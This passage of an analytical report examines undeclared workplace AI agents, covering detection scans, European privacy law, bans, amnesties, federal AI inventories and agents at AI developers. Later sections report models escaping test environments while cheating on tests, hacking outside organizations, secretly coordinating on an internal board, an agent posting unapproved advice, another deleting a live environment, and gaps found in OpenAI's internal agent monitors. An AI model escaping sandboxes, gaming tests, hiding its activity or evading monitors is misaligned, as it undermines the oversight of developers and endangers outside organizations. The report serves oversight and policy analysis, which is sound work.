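| What the company counts | Total | Unapproved |
|---|---|---|
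| Different tools found | 11 | 10 (91%) |
| Installations found | 310 | 10 (3%) |
| Agents found in use this month | 122 | 2 (2%) |
| Agents actually in use this month | 123 | 3 (2%) |

The company could truthfully announce that 91% of its AI tools are unapproved, even though its scan missed one of the three unapproved agents in use. It could measure coverage better by counting each person's use of each agent over a fixed period, such as 30 days, and listing unused installations separately.

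### What the law requires before a search

Scanning takes little computing power. Canale and Soulis's detector needs about 0.15 seconds per scan and, if it runs every hour, less than ten seconds of processor time per laptop per day. Monitoring employees raises larger problems, and European law restricts it. Canale and Soulis discuss the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and French law, which are among the strictest.

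The GDPR requires employers to have a legal basis for processing personal data. Canale and Soulis think the usual basis for a scan is the employer's legitimate interest in securing its systems, though public authorities need a different basis for their official tasks. Consent rarely works because employees aren't really free to refuse. For the same reason, clicking "I accept" on a notice about an agent shows at most that the employee received the information.

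The employer must also limit the data to what it needs and tell employees about the collection. If the processing is likely to put their rights at high risk, the employer must first assess whether it is necessary and proportionate. Canale and Soulis advise employers to assume that hourly scans of every laptop require this assessment. Even if the scans record only the names of tools, over time they show when each person works with an agent. The employer therefore has to decide how long to keep the results and who may search them.

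Under French labor law, an employer also can't use a device to collect personal information about employees without first telling them about it. A company with at least 50 employees must inform and consult its works council, a body that represents staff, before introducing a way to monitor their activity. Any restriction on employees' rights must suit the task and be proportionate to its aim. The French data protection authority generally considers permanent surveillance excessive and expects employers to check whether something less intrusive would work.

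That last requirement gives employers a legal reason to invite staff to declare their agents before scanning for them. A company that has done this, and can show that the answers left a serious gap, probably has a better case for scanning than one that never asked. The rules also make a surprise audit difficult in France, but an announced search suits an amnesty better.

### Silent scans and visible notices

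A company can choose whether to tell someone when a scan finds an agent on their laptop, even when staff know that scans happen. Microsoft's deployment guidance describes scans that don't notify users. Canale and Soulis's detector instead shows a notice listing the tools it found and whether each is approved. The notice comes back after every scan until the agent is gone or approved.

The case for the notice is strongest for employees who didn't know there was a rule, because it tells them while they are using the agent and gives them someone to contact. A silent scan gives the security team a list but doesn't help those employees comply. But the notice doesn't prove much about what they understood. Canale and Soulis point out that the record shows only that a program ran under the user's identity, not that the user read the text.

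A notice also makes false alarms more harmful. A security analyst can dismiss a mistaken report in a few minutes, but a programmer who gets hourly warnings about an ordinary script will soon stop taking them seriously. Canale and Soulis therefore recommend that the company inform and consult staff, then run a silent trial to measure false alarms and complete the list of approved tools before it shows any notices. They leave open how often the notice should reappear.

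The notice's wording could affect whether people say more. An early version said that users remained responsible for anything an agent did on their computer. Canale and Soulis removed this statement because it could misstate the law in countries such as France, where employees' liability to their employer is limited. The statement might also have discouraged an analyst from admitting that an agent had been sending unreviewed emails. The current notice doesn't include a question about what the agent does, but a link to a short registration form would give users an easy way to explain.

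### Whether monitoring leads to more rule-breaking

The models of self-reporting assume that a higher chance of detection makes people more likely to come forward. But monitoring may also change how employees feel about the rules. Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2023), in *Stripped of Agency*, found that it can make them break more rules. They first surveyed American employees. Those whose employers monitored them were more likely to take unapproved breaks or ignore instructions, for example, but this could mean that employers monitor staff who already misbehave.

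Thiel and colleagues ran an experiment in which participants did a series of tasks and had a chance to cheat. Those who were told they were under electronic surveillance cheated more. The researchers attribute this to people feeling less responsible for their own conduct when they are watched, because controlling it seems to be the watcher's job. The effect was weaker among employees who thought their employer treated them fairly.

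Research as a whole suggests a much smaller effect. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance, and counterproductive work behavior* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined earlier studies. It found a correlation of only 0.09 between monitoring and harmful behavior at work, and almost no relationship between monitoring and performance. Many of the studies were surveys, so even this weak link may not be causal. A second review, by Ravid, White and colleagues (2023), found that monitoring increases stress and found no evidence that it improves performance. Employees had better attitudes toward monitoring when it was more open and less invasive.

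Most of this research concerns employers who track how people work, for example by measuring typing speed or time away from desks. A scan that records only the names of AI tools is less personal, so employees may resent it less. None of these studies measured whether monitoring makes employees less willing to disclose a tool they are hiding. An employer could test this by introducing scans in randomly chosen departments first and comparing how many agents people declare there and in other departments, provided it had told everyone about the plan. In the meantime, it could make resentment less likely by showing employees their own scan results and letting them correct mistakes before a manager sees the results.

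## Bans, declaration orders and amnesties for AI tools so far

Employers and governments have had to respond to unapproved AI tools without good evidence on what makes people disclose them. Some have banned a tool, others have ordered people or offices to declare what they use, and many advisers recommend an amnesty. Public accounts usually describe the announcement but seldom give the number of tools revealed. The fullest results come from audits of the lists of AI uses that US federal agencies must keep.

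### Bans on ChatGPT and OpenClaw

JPMorgan Chase cut off access to ChatGPT in 2023, and Samsung followed with its own restriction. *Shadow AI Is Already Here*, a blog post from Archos Labs, adds that Amazon and Apple imposed similar restrictions and that employees kept using whatever worked. The post offers no measurement to support the claim about employees, but surveys make it plausible. *Why Smart Companies Are Granting AI Immunity to Their Employees* (Almassian, 2025) cites a survey in which 46% of workers said they would keep using unapproved AI tools even if their employer banned them. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that two-thirds of office workers admitted to secretly using banned AI tools.

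More is known about the bans on OpenClaw, a personal agent that people run on their own hardware. Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use* reproduces much of a February 2026 Wired report in which executives at three companies described what they had told their staff.

| Company | Instruction to staff | Use the company knew about |
|---|---|---|
| Meta (one executive's team) | Keep OpenClaw off regular work laptops or risk losing your job | Not reported |
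| Massive (internet proxy tools, 20 employees) | Keep it off all company hardware and away from work-linked accounts | None, according to its chief executive |
| Valere (software) | Its use is strictly banned | An employee had posted about it |

The Meta executive spoke anonymously and described a warning to one team, so it may not have been company policy. As reported, the warning covered only work laptops, so it would not have applied to the insurance analyst's agent, which runs on a small computer at home and logs in to the company's email. Massive's wording would have covered that agent because it mentioned accounts as well as hardware.

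Massive also benefited from acting early. Its chief executive, Jason Grad, sent his warning on January 26 and says no employee had installed the program by then, so nobody had to give up a tool they relied on or confess to using it. Massive had 20 employees, so he may well have been right, but a larger company could hardly know this without a search.

If a threat of dismissal extends to employees who confess to having already installed the agent, their safest course is to delete it and say nothing. The company then has one fewer agent on its laptops, which may be all the executive wanted, but it never learns what the agent read or which scripts it left running. A later search may not reveal much. Valere's chief executive, Guy Pistone, told Wired that OpenClaw is "pretty good at cleaning up some of its actions".

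Bans are also less effective when senior people ignore them. The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, describes a meeting of security leaders where someone asked how to handle shadow AI when executives were already using banned tools. The group spent the next two hours on that question. An employee who knows the boss uses a banned tool has an excuse to do the same, and will probably doubt that the company enforces the rule.

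### What Valere's staff may have learned about asking first

Valere's ban began on January 29, when an employee posted about OpenClaw in a Slack channel the company keeps for sharing new technology to try. The president quickly replied that OpenClaw was strictly banned. Pistone's reason was that an agent on a developer's machine could reach the company's cloud services and its clients' sensitive information, including credit card details.

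A week later, Pistone let the company's research team run OpenClaw on an employee's old computer to look for flaws and possible fixes. The team advised limiting who could give the agent orders and putting a password on its control panel if the panel was exposed to the internet. It also warned that users have to accept that the agent can be tricked, for example by an email containing hidden instructions to send out files. Pistone then gave a team 60 days to find out whether the agent could be made safe enough for business, and said the company would do without it if not. Wired published its report before the 60 days were up.

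The employee did what most security teams would ask for by mentioning the tool in the channel meant for it, and colleagues who read the exchange saw that the answer was an immediate ban. Nobody at Valere could now say that no rule mentioned OpenClaw, so any colleague already using it would have had reason to wish that the post had never appeared. The freelancer who told Hwang and colleagues that it was better to ask for forgiveness than permission would have seen the ban as confirmation.

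But the post also seems to have led to an official trial within a week, which no secret user could have arranged. If the company told everyone about the trial and credited the person who raised the subject, staff may have concluded that a tool will be considered fairly if they ask. It isn't clear from Wired's account which lesson they drew.

The president could have given the same protection by replying, for example, "Don't install it yet. The research team will test it, and we'll tell you by the end of March what we've decided." Grad's message to Massive's staff came closer, since calling the tool "currently unvetted" at least implies that the company might vet it. His policy of "mitigate first, investigate second" seems sensible for an agent with broad access to a machine, provided that staff hear about both steps.

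### China's order to declare OpenClaw

In March 2026 Chinese authorities went beyond banning OpenClaw and told some organizations to find out who already had it. Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026), citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reports that government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, had received notices warning them against installing OpenClaw on office devices. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (Parashuraman, 2026, *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*).

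The notices set different rules. According to ThePrint's *China restricts govt use of OpenClaw AI apps over security concerns* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's full report, several recipients had to notify their superiors if they had already installed related apps, so that the apps could be checked and possibly removed. Some employees were barred from installing OpenClaw on office computers or on personal phones that used the company's network. One source said the ban extended to the families of military personnel. Other notices only required approval before use.

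Staff were also hearing that the authorities wanted people to use OpenClaw, so a bank employee could reasonably have thought a week before the ban that installing it was patriotic. Local governments in cities such as Shenzhen and Wuxi were offering subsidies worth millions of yuan to companies that built on it, and Tencent and Alibaba were selling their own versions. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* reports that the technology ministry's vulnerability database published guidelines for using it securely in the same week as the ban.

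The number of installations declared and the penalty for not declaring are not public. As reported, the notices did not promise leniency, and they said that employees might lose the program. The earlier worked example suggests how hard it is to get people to declare on these terms. Suppose an employee faces no penalty for declaring, a 90% chance of losing the agent if they declare it, and a 10% chance of being caught if they don't. With the same values as before for the agent and the loss of standing, the penalty for hiding it would have to reach 365 days' pay before declaring became the better choice. An employee dismissed from a state bank might lose that much, so an order backed by dismissal could work where one backed by an ordinary reprimand would not.

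One advantage of an order over an amnesty is that it removes the excuse that nobody asked. But these notices seem to have required a response only from people who had installed the program, so anyone who responded stood out. Cui describes "self-inspections" in which Chinese tax offices require an answer from everybody. A form requiring every employee to tick "installed" or "not installed" would have given slightly more protection to those who told the truth and forced the others to lie in writing.

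### The lists that American agencies must keep

A 2020 executive order required American federal agencies to list their uses of AI, and Congress made the requirement law in 2022. Agencies publish a list every year of their "use cases", meaning specific situations in which they design, develop, buy or use AI.

These lists mostly contain official projects with a budget and a responsible unit. Agencies may leave some common commercial products out of the public version, and an employee's own agent would probably never appear. The lists therefore provide little direct evidence about hidden agents. They are still a test of self-reporting under easy conditions, because the people who fill them in usually have their managers' backing and are not confessing to anything.

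The lists have grown quickly, but the rate of growth is uncertain. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives totals of 1,757 for 2024 and 3,611 for 2025, an increase of 105%. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the increase at 69%, which implies a 2024 count of about 2,130. Some of the growth probably reflects clearer instructions on what to report. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analyzed the lists for Brookings, told FedScoop that the growth probably came from both better reporting and more AI, and also from NASA, whose list had grown enormously.

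Brookings also notes that some offices are unsure what to report and in how much detail. Agencies must give extra information about "high-impact" uses, which are those that decisions about people's rights or safety are mainly based on. For more than 85% of the high-impact uses deployed in 2025, agencies left out some of the required information on how they were managing the risks.

### What the auditors found missing

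The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has checked these lists several times. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examined lists from 20 agencies, covering about 1,200 current and planned uses. Fifteen of the 20 had incomplete or inaccurate entries, and two had listed things that turned out not to be AI. The review mostly assessed the quality of existing entries, so it could not show how much agencies had left out.

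GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a March 2026 report on the tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), was a more revealing check. It compared each project's start date with the date it entered the IRS's inventory. The IRS had reported 10 uses of AI in 2022. GAO found 43 others that had begun before the first list came out that August but did not appear in the internal inventory until 2023 or later. The first list contained about 10 of the 53 uses now known to have been under way, or 19%.

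This is a rare, if rough, estimate of coverage from a real organization. The rules on what to list changed in the meantime, so some of the 43 may not have belonged on the first list. A project also counts as begun when managers approve resources for it, which may be long before anyone uses it. Any uses the IRS still hasn't found would lower the figure. An employer could make the same estimate by asking everyone who registers an agent when they started using it, but people may not want to answer if the date shows how long they broke a rule.

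In one of the longer delays, the IRS began work in November 2022 on a tool to identify users of its systems who might be insider threats, but did not add it to the inventory until June 2025. By then the inventory had 126 active uses, but GAO found that it still lacked several tools that criminal investigators used to gather information online. It had also lacked the AI that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities, until GAO pointed out the omission.

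Officials responsible for the missing entries knew that the inventory existed but didn't realize that it covered AI bought through contracts. In the case of ID.me, they didn't know that the contractor used AI. The investigators also found the instructions unclear, and said officials might have left tools out to avoid revealing law enforcement information to outsiders. Most of these explanations had nothing to do with fear of punishment, so a promise of immunity would have made little difference, as with most of the unreported harm in hospitals.

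GAO pointed out that IRS procurement staff had not reviewed existing contracts for AI, which would have meant going through thousands of documents. An official who had tried searching them by keyword thought this approach was feasible, although a contract may describe the result the agency wants without mentioning the technology. GAO suggested that procurement staff and the inventory team choose the search terms together.

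The two sides also disagreed about how much an entry should contain. GAO found at least one problem in 62 entries. Some, for example, didn't state the expected benefits of the AI or whether the project was active or paused. IRS officials said that after staff cuts they had accepted entries with little more than a name, a contact and a business unit, because they preferred a partial entry to none. Accepting partial entries seems right for a first disclosure, since the contact gives the team somebody to ask. But the IRS had also suspended the reviews in which it would have questioned those contacts.

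The audit found one benefit of registering that doesn't depend on penalties. Two IRS units had each built AI to analyze the same tax form, and staff in one unit said they might not have built theirs if they had known about the other sooner. Employees who can check a register before building an agent benefit when their colleagues' agents are listed on it, so they have a selfish reason to want them there.

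In May 2026, USDA Office of Inspector General's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) found that the Department of Agriculture's list of 82 AI uses could not be verified as complete, because the department relied solely on asking owners once a year. The inspectors objected that the department had no independent way to check for missing uses and that a list made this way can create a false sense of security, though they did not name any AI that was missing. The department agreed to add a checklist to every technology purchase, which would identify purchased AI but not a free program like OpenClaw.

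The same inspection shows that self-reporting can reveal unsanctioned use. Of the 82 uses, 73 had started operating without the security authorization that the department's rules require, but their owners had listed them anyway. These uses were unsanctioned but declared, in this report's terms, and the department could have begun reviewing them as soon as it had the list. It apparently didn't, so the inspectors found most of them still without authorization.

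An agency may not produce a list even when the law requires one. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review of the Small Business Administration published in May, found that the agency released its first inventory in March 2026. It had published none from 2021 through 2024, according to MeriTalk, and the first one contained seven early-stage projects. Officials could not tell GAO why there were no earlier inventories, because the responsible staff had changed and left little documentation. GAO recommended that the agency write down who is responsible for the inventory.

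An inventory can also satisfy auditors while telling readers little. GAO found in February 2026 that the Department of Homeland Security's inventory contained the required information, but EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) notes that it has little on how well the department's immigration enforcement tools perform. GAO's latest report, *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026), puts the Defense Department's total at 378 uses. The department's own officials supplied that number, so it covers the uses they know about, which may not be all of them.

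### Amnesties that advisers recommend

Consultants and compliance specialists have published a good deal of fairly consistent advice on workplace AI amnesties. The Compliance Podcast Network recommends keeping the amnesty open for 30 days. The compliance team then sorts the disclosures by risk, based on whether the AI influences decisions about customers or employees, whether it handles confidential data, whether a person reviews the output and whether outsiders see it. After the 30 days, the company turns the results into a permanent register and makes disclosure part of its normal procedures.

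Those questions would quickly show that the insurance analyst's agent is a serious case, because it handles medical details and sends replies that nobody reviews. A colleague's agent that sorts calendar invitations would need only a brief check.

Almassian's version focuses more on what employees get in return. He advises companies to create a fast approval process for popular tools and set up places where teams can try new ones under supervision. This is also advice, but it would ease employees' fear of losing a useful agent.

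EPC Group, a consultancy, recommends that the promise cover breaches of company policy disclosed during the window but not separate breaches of the law. That limit is reasonable, since an employer can't forgive a breach of privacy law on a regulator's behalf. But the analyst may not know whether copying customers' medical details into a spreadsheet every night broke the law, and people who aren't sure the promise covers them may decide not to come forward. The announcement would be more useful if it gave examples, including at least one of an agent with access to customer data, and said what would happen to the person who disclosed it.

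As of early December 2026, no named organization appears to have published the results of an AI amnesty. Almassian writes that the smartest companies are launching such programs, but doesn't name any. The recommended 30-day period isn't based on any published comparison with shorter or longer ones.

The only figure in circulation comes from a consultant's toolkit. Armbruster offers a "no-penalty disclosure" form for companies to send to all employees, and says that one unnamed client got a 94% response rate with the same wording. Even if the figure is accurate, it measures how many people returned the form, not how many answered truthfully. At a company with 200 employees, 50 of whom use an undeclared agent, 188 could return the form and only 15 mention an agent. The response rate would be 94%, but the company would have learned about only 30% of the people who use one.

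Still, sending the form to everybody reaches people who would disclose an agent only if asked. The form's introduction also tells employees that the company wants to learn from their experience, not restrict it. A company should include that sentence only if it is true, because the first person who loses an agent after filling in the form will tell the others.

### What case reports cannot show

None of these cases has a comparison group. If a company finds 40 copies of OpenClaw in February, bans it, and finds 10 in April, the ban may have caused the drop, but many users might have lost interest anyway after the height of the craze, and others may have moved their agents to home computers where the company's scan couldn't find them. An amnesty that brings in 60 declarations is just as hard to interpret if the company also bought good approved tools and announced a scan that month.

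A company's response also depends on its circumstances. One that has just discovered a leak is more likely to threaten dismissal, and one whose staff already trust it is more likely to offer an amnesty. If the second company receives more disclosures, the reason may be that trust rather than the amnesty. A company could avoid this problem by first offering the amnesty to a randomly chosen half of its departments and running the same scan on both halves.

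The cases that become public are also a selected sample. Fortune (2025) presents an unnamed insurance company that discovered 27 unauthorized tools as an example of handling shadow AI well. The number doesn't show how many tools the insurer missed. A company whose amnesty drew three replies would have little reason to talk to a journalist, and neither would one that received 300 if the list amounted to a record of possible privacy breaches. Consultants who sell amnesty templates can choose which client to mention.

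Federal agencies have much less control over what becomes public, because GAO and the inspectors general publish their findings even when they are unfavorable. That is probably why most documented failures in keeping lists of AI come from government. Private companies may do better or worse, but they rarely have to let an outsider check their lists and publish the result.

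## Undeclared agents among AI developers' own staff

The companies that train the most capable AI models also employ many of the people best able to build an agent. Suppose a research engineer at one of them is tired of getting up at night to restart crashed training runs. The engineer asks a coding assistant to write an agent that reads the error messages, corrects the settings and restarts the run, and it works within minutes. Nobody else knows about the agent, which uses a model the company hasn't released yet and has the engineer's own login to the company's training computers.

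The insurance analyst's agent could expose customers' medical details, while the engineer's agent may be able to reach the company's training code and its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copied the weights could run the model without the company's safeguards. The engineer's agent could also spoil an experiment by "correcting" a setting that someone had chosen deliberately, and the researchers trying to explain the results wouldn't know that an agent had changed anything.

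The company may also know little about how an unreleased model fails. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a limited internal trial of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's existing tests hadn't caught, so OpenAI paused access. It built new tests, began monitoring the model's whole sequence of actions, and gave users more control before it restored limited access. OpenAI could learn from these failures because it was watching the trial. When an undeclared agent fails in a new way, its owner may be the only person who finds out, and may blame the failure on a bad prompt.

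Staff at these companies also have less reason to think an agent needs permission, because their employer makes agents and wants people to use them. This encouragement probably reduces the shame of admitting to one, since Atlassian found almost no laziness penalty among people whose teams celebrated AI use. But it also makes an agent seem too ordinary to mention, much as the professor thought AI was no more worth disclosing than Excel.

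### What the company's own logs would show

An AI developer runs its own models, so it can record each request to them, including the sender, the model and the text. Most other employers have to infer that an agent exists from traces on laptops and in accounts. An agent's requests normally contain the result of its previous action, so the recorded text shows the cycle of action and result that makes it an agent. The ordinary scripts that look like agents in a laptop scan don't appear in these records, because they never call a model.

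These logs can show that an agent is running, but not whether anyone approved it. To find undeclared agents, the company would have to compare the logs with its register, and that works only if each registered agent has its own identity, as IMDA recommends. Suppose the engineer has registered one coding agent and runs two others with the same login. All three appear in the logs under one account that matches an entry in the register, so the comparison doesn't reveal the two undeclared agents.

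How much the logs show also depends on how the agent reaches its model:

| Route to the model | What the developer's model logs contain | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| The company's model, through a work account | Every request, under the employee's name | Whether this is a separate agent or an approved tool |
| The company's model, through a key the team shares | Every request | Whose agent it is |
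| The company's public product, through a personal account | Every request, among those of millions of customers | That the user is an employee |
| A copy of the company's model, started directly on research computers | Possibly nothing | That anyone is using the copy as an agent |
| A rival's model | Nothing | The agent |
| A freely available model on a laptop | Nothing | The agent |

The logs also miss scripts that an agent has left behind, unless those scripts call a model themselves.

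A developer could in principle search its customers' accounts for staff using undeclared agents. But customers never expected their accounts to be searched for this purpose, and an employee's personal account may contain their medical questions as well as their agent. Asking staff whether they use personal accounts for work seems much better.

Copies of a model running on research computers are a problem specific to AI developers. Researchers can run some tests without going through the system that serves ordinary users. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company's monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, and hadn't covered every use of a model with tools. So a company can own every computer its models run on and still have no complete record of what they do unless it builds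 one.

Staff at AI developers use rivals' agents. Wired reported in August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its Claude models, saying that OpenAI's technical staff had used Anthropic's coding tools in breach of its terms. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' systems was standard in the industry. The account does not show whether OpenAI's management had approved the use. It does show that when an employee runs an agent on a rival's model, the rival holds the log. The rival may also receive confidential code in the agent's requests.

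A search of laptops or expense claims can still reveal some of these agents. But AI developers employ unusually many people who know what a scan looks for and could switch to a model running on their own laptop.

### Which agents an amnesty would add

The earlier worked example can show how the logs change an engineer's choice. The values, in days' pay, are still 5 for lost standing, 40 for the agent and 50 for the penalty, which a full amnesty waives for those who disclose. The chances below are new and, like the values, invented.

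| | Agent on the company's own model | Agent on a rival's model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the company finds it | 80% | 10% |
| Chance of losing it after disclosing | 10% | 90% |
| Cost of disclosing | 9 | 41 |
| Cost of silence | 76 | 9.5 |

The engineer would disclose the first agent, because the company will probably find it anyway and will usually let the engineer keep it. The second agent sends confidential code to a competitor, so the company has good reason to shut it down, and the engineer would hide it because it is hard to find. A developer that announced an amnesty on these terms might get many declarations, but nearly all of them would be for agents that were already in its logs.

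The declarations would still be useful, because the engineer can explain what the agent is for. But to learn about the second kind of agent, the company has to reduce what the engineer loses by disclosing it. It could offer to rebuild the agent on one of its own models. If the rebuilt version is slightly worse, and the difference is worth 4 days' pay to the engineer, disclosing means losing the equivalent of 9 days' pay in total, slightly less than staying silent. AI developers can easily make this offer because they already have the models. The offer won't work if the rival's model is much better at the task, which may be why the engineer chose it.

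### Undeclared agents and agents that overstep

Whether a company knew about an agent is a separate question from whether the agent did only what people had allowed. The phrase "gone rogue", common in headlines when an agent causes trouble at an AI developer, doesn't distinguish between the two. If the agent is undeclared, the company hasn't allowed anything, so the second question is whether the agent did only what its user allowed.

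| | Stays within its permission | Exceeds its permission |
|---|---|---|
| Declared | An approved coding agent fixes the bug its user asked it to fix | An approved coding agent also changes a live system without asking |
| Undeclared | The engineer's agent restarts crashed runs | The engineer's agent deletes another team's files to make room for a run |

In March 2026, Meta confirmed that one of its in-house agents had posted advice on an internal forum without an employee's approval, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race*. Citing The Information, Axios reported that another employee followed the advice, which set off a security incident that gave employees access to sensitive company and customer information. Meta said it had no evidence that any of them had looked at the data.

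Meta built the agent, so it knew the tool existed. The public account doesn't show whether anyone had to register each use of it, so someone may have failed to register this one. But registering it wouldn't have stopped the post. Software that blocked the agent from publishing anything until a person approved it might have. The damage also happened only because a person acted on the advice, so it would have helped if colleagues could see that an agent had written it and nobody had checked it.

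The same article mentions a case at Amazon Web Services that fits the table less well. Citing the Financial Times, it says that an agent with misconfigured permissions deleted and recreated a live environment, causing a 13-hour outage. The agent may have done only what its settings allowed. A register of what each agent was for and what it could do might have shown the mismatch beforehand, if anyone had compared the two.

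In the summer, three developers admitted that models had got out of test environments. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*, describes what each company found:

| Developer | What happened | How it came about |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two models breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data | They escaped a secure test environment while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test |
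| Anthropic | Claude models hacked three organizations | They exploited weaknesses in their test environments |
| Meta | A model exploited a security vulnerability | An outside testing company, Irregular, had accidentally given it internet access |

All of this happened during evaluations that the developers or their contractors had set up. The agents were known but exceeded their permission, and no employee had a hidden agent to disclose. An amnesty would therefore have revealed nothing, and a complete register would already have listed the agents when they broke out.

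A company can also know about an agent without knowing everything it does. OpenAI's researchers later learned that, before the breach, its models had used an internal messaging board to help one another with tasks without the company's knowledge.

Anthropic discovered its three cases by reviewing its own tests after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Qatalyst similarly searched its bankers' messages after seeing other firms fined. One honest report can therefore help reveal problems elsewhere that the reporter knows nothing about. None of the calculations about a single employee include this benefit.

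Employees can help by reporting agents that overstep, but these would be incident reports, like a pilot's report of straying from the assigned altitude. An engineer who notices that a registered agent has changed the wrong files has broken no rule by owning it. The engineer may still hesitate to report it, because the company might take the agent away from everybody. But staff who remember that OpenAI restored limited access to its long-running model may be more willing to report the next failure.

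### What developers say they monitor

OpenAI has published the most detail about how it monitors models inside the company. Under the system it described in August 2026, detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token, a word or piece of a word. They pass anything suspicious to more sophisticated automated investigators, which check the model's actions and available reasoning for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to defeat safeguards. If the system finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

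At that time OpenAI required this monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as its Sol model could use tools. It extended the rule to all tool use by Astra, a more advanced model still in development. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

The Astra rule covers undeclared agents because it applies to the model rather than to a list of registered agents. If the engineer builds an agent on Astra and tells nobody, OpenAI must still monitor what the agent does. No ordinary employer has comparable monitoring, because a company that rents a model can't inspect the model's internal activity. But the system looks for dangerous behavior, and most undeclared agents do routine work. The agent that restarts training runs might never trigger an alert, so OpenAI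 could remain unaware of it even if the system works as intended.

A declaration would also make the monitoring more accurate. If an agent deletes 40 old copies of a model, a reviewer needs to know whether its user wanted that. If the agent is in the register, the reviewer can look up what it is for and what it may delete. Otherwise, they have to guess from the conversation or ask the engineer, who may be unavailable.

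OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a detection system with four automated layers followed by a human response. OpenAI also audits its current internal traffic and tests the monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. One aim is to monitor agents without giving them an incentive to hide what they do. Employers have the same difficulty monitoring staff, as Canale and Soulis argued when they chose not to block the agents they found.

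*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) found gaps in the monitoring as it stood in July. OpenAI says it has patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't checked this claim, according to *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026).

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and public release. OpenAI contains models in isolated environments during research, then relies on alignment tests and close monitoring when staff begin to use them. An engineer with an undeclared agent may have received the unreleased model for a research test and then started using it for everyday work, without the alignment tests and monitoring that internal deployment needs.

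Other developers have said less about who uses agents internally. In August 2026, Anthropic argued that its safeguards prevent the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic cited a 186-page risk report in support, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, extends its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach certain levels of AI research skill. Meta promised a full account of its testing incident once it had the facts. One Meta executive's warning about OpenClaw is more relevant because it concerned a tool that staff might install themselves.

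No AI developer appears to have published a count of the undeclared agents its staff use. The nearest thing is OpenAI's voluntary scheme for disclosing model misbehavior. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior over the previous six months. Those reports cover how models behaved, so they could miss an undeclared agent whose model did nothing wrong.

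A developer could fairly easily publish the share of agents' requests to its own models that come from registered agents. If registered agents sent 9 million of 10 million such requests in a month, the figure would be 90%. It would not cover agents that use rivals' models, and it would give little weight to an agent that makes ten requests a day, however sensitive its work.

### Code that doesn't mention AI

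In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, reports that around 500,000 lines leaked and quotes Anthropic attributing the leak to human error in packaging a release. The code included an "undercover mode". *Inside Claude Code*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says this mode lets the agent add files to public software projects without a signature or any other sign of its involvement. The article suggests that Anthropic may use the mode to test advanced models.

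According to the security company Trend Micro, the mode has a narrower purpose, which is to stop the agent from accidentally revealing internal information, such as model code names, when Anthropic's staff contribute to public projects. Preventing such leaks is sensible, but it doesn't require hiding that an AI took part. The volunteers who maintain a public project may want to check AI-written code differently or refuse it altogether, and they can't do either if the code isn't marked.

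These agents aren't necessarily undeclared, because Anthropic built the tool and can know which employees use it. The mode keeps information from outsiders, but it could still affect what staff disclose internally. An employer that asks its engineers to be open about their agents will sound less convincing if it also gives them a tool for leaving AI's name off their work. An employer that counted agents by looking for their signatures in its code would also miss any that ran in such a mode.

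### Whether the law protects someone who reports their own agent

AI developers already have channels through which staff can report safety problems. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework lets any employee raise concerns about possible violations. In its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised a way to report possible breaches anonymously and protection from retaliation. Both policies are meant for failures by the company, such as releasing a model without the required tests, whereas an engineer who used an undeclared agent would be reporting their own violation.

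California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars companies that develop frontier models from retaliating against certain employees who report a danger, whether to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the authority to deal with it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what they have done about the report.

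The engineer would probably fail two of the law's tests for protection. The law protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and someone who keeps training runs going may not qualify. The report must also concern either a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". An agent that restarts training runs is far from a catastrophic risk, which the law limits to certain kinds of incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

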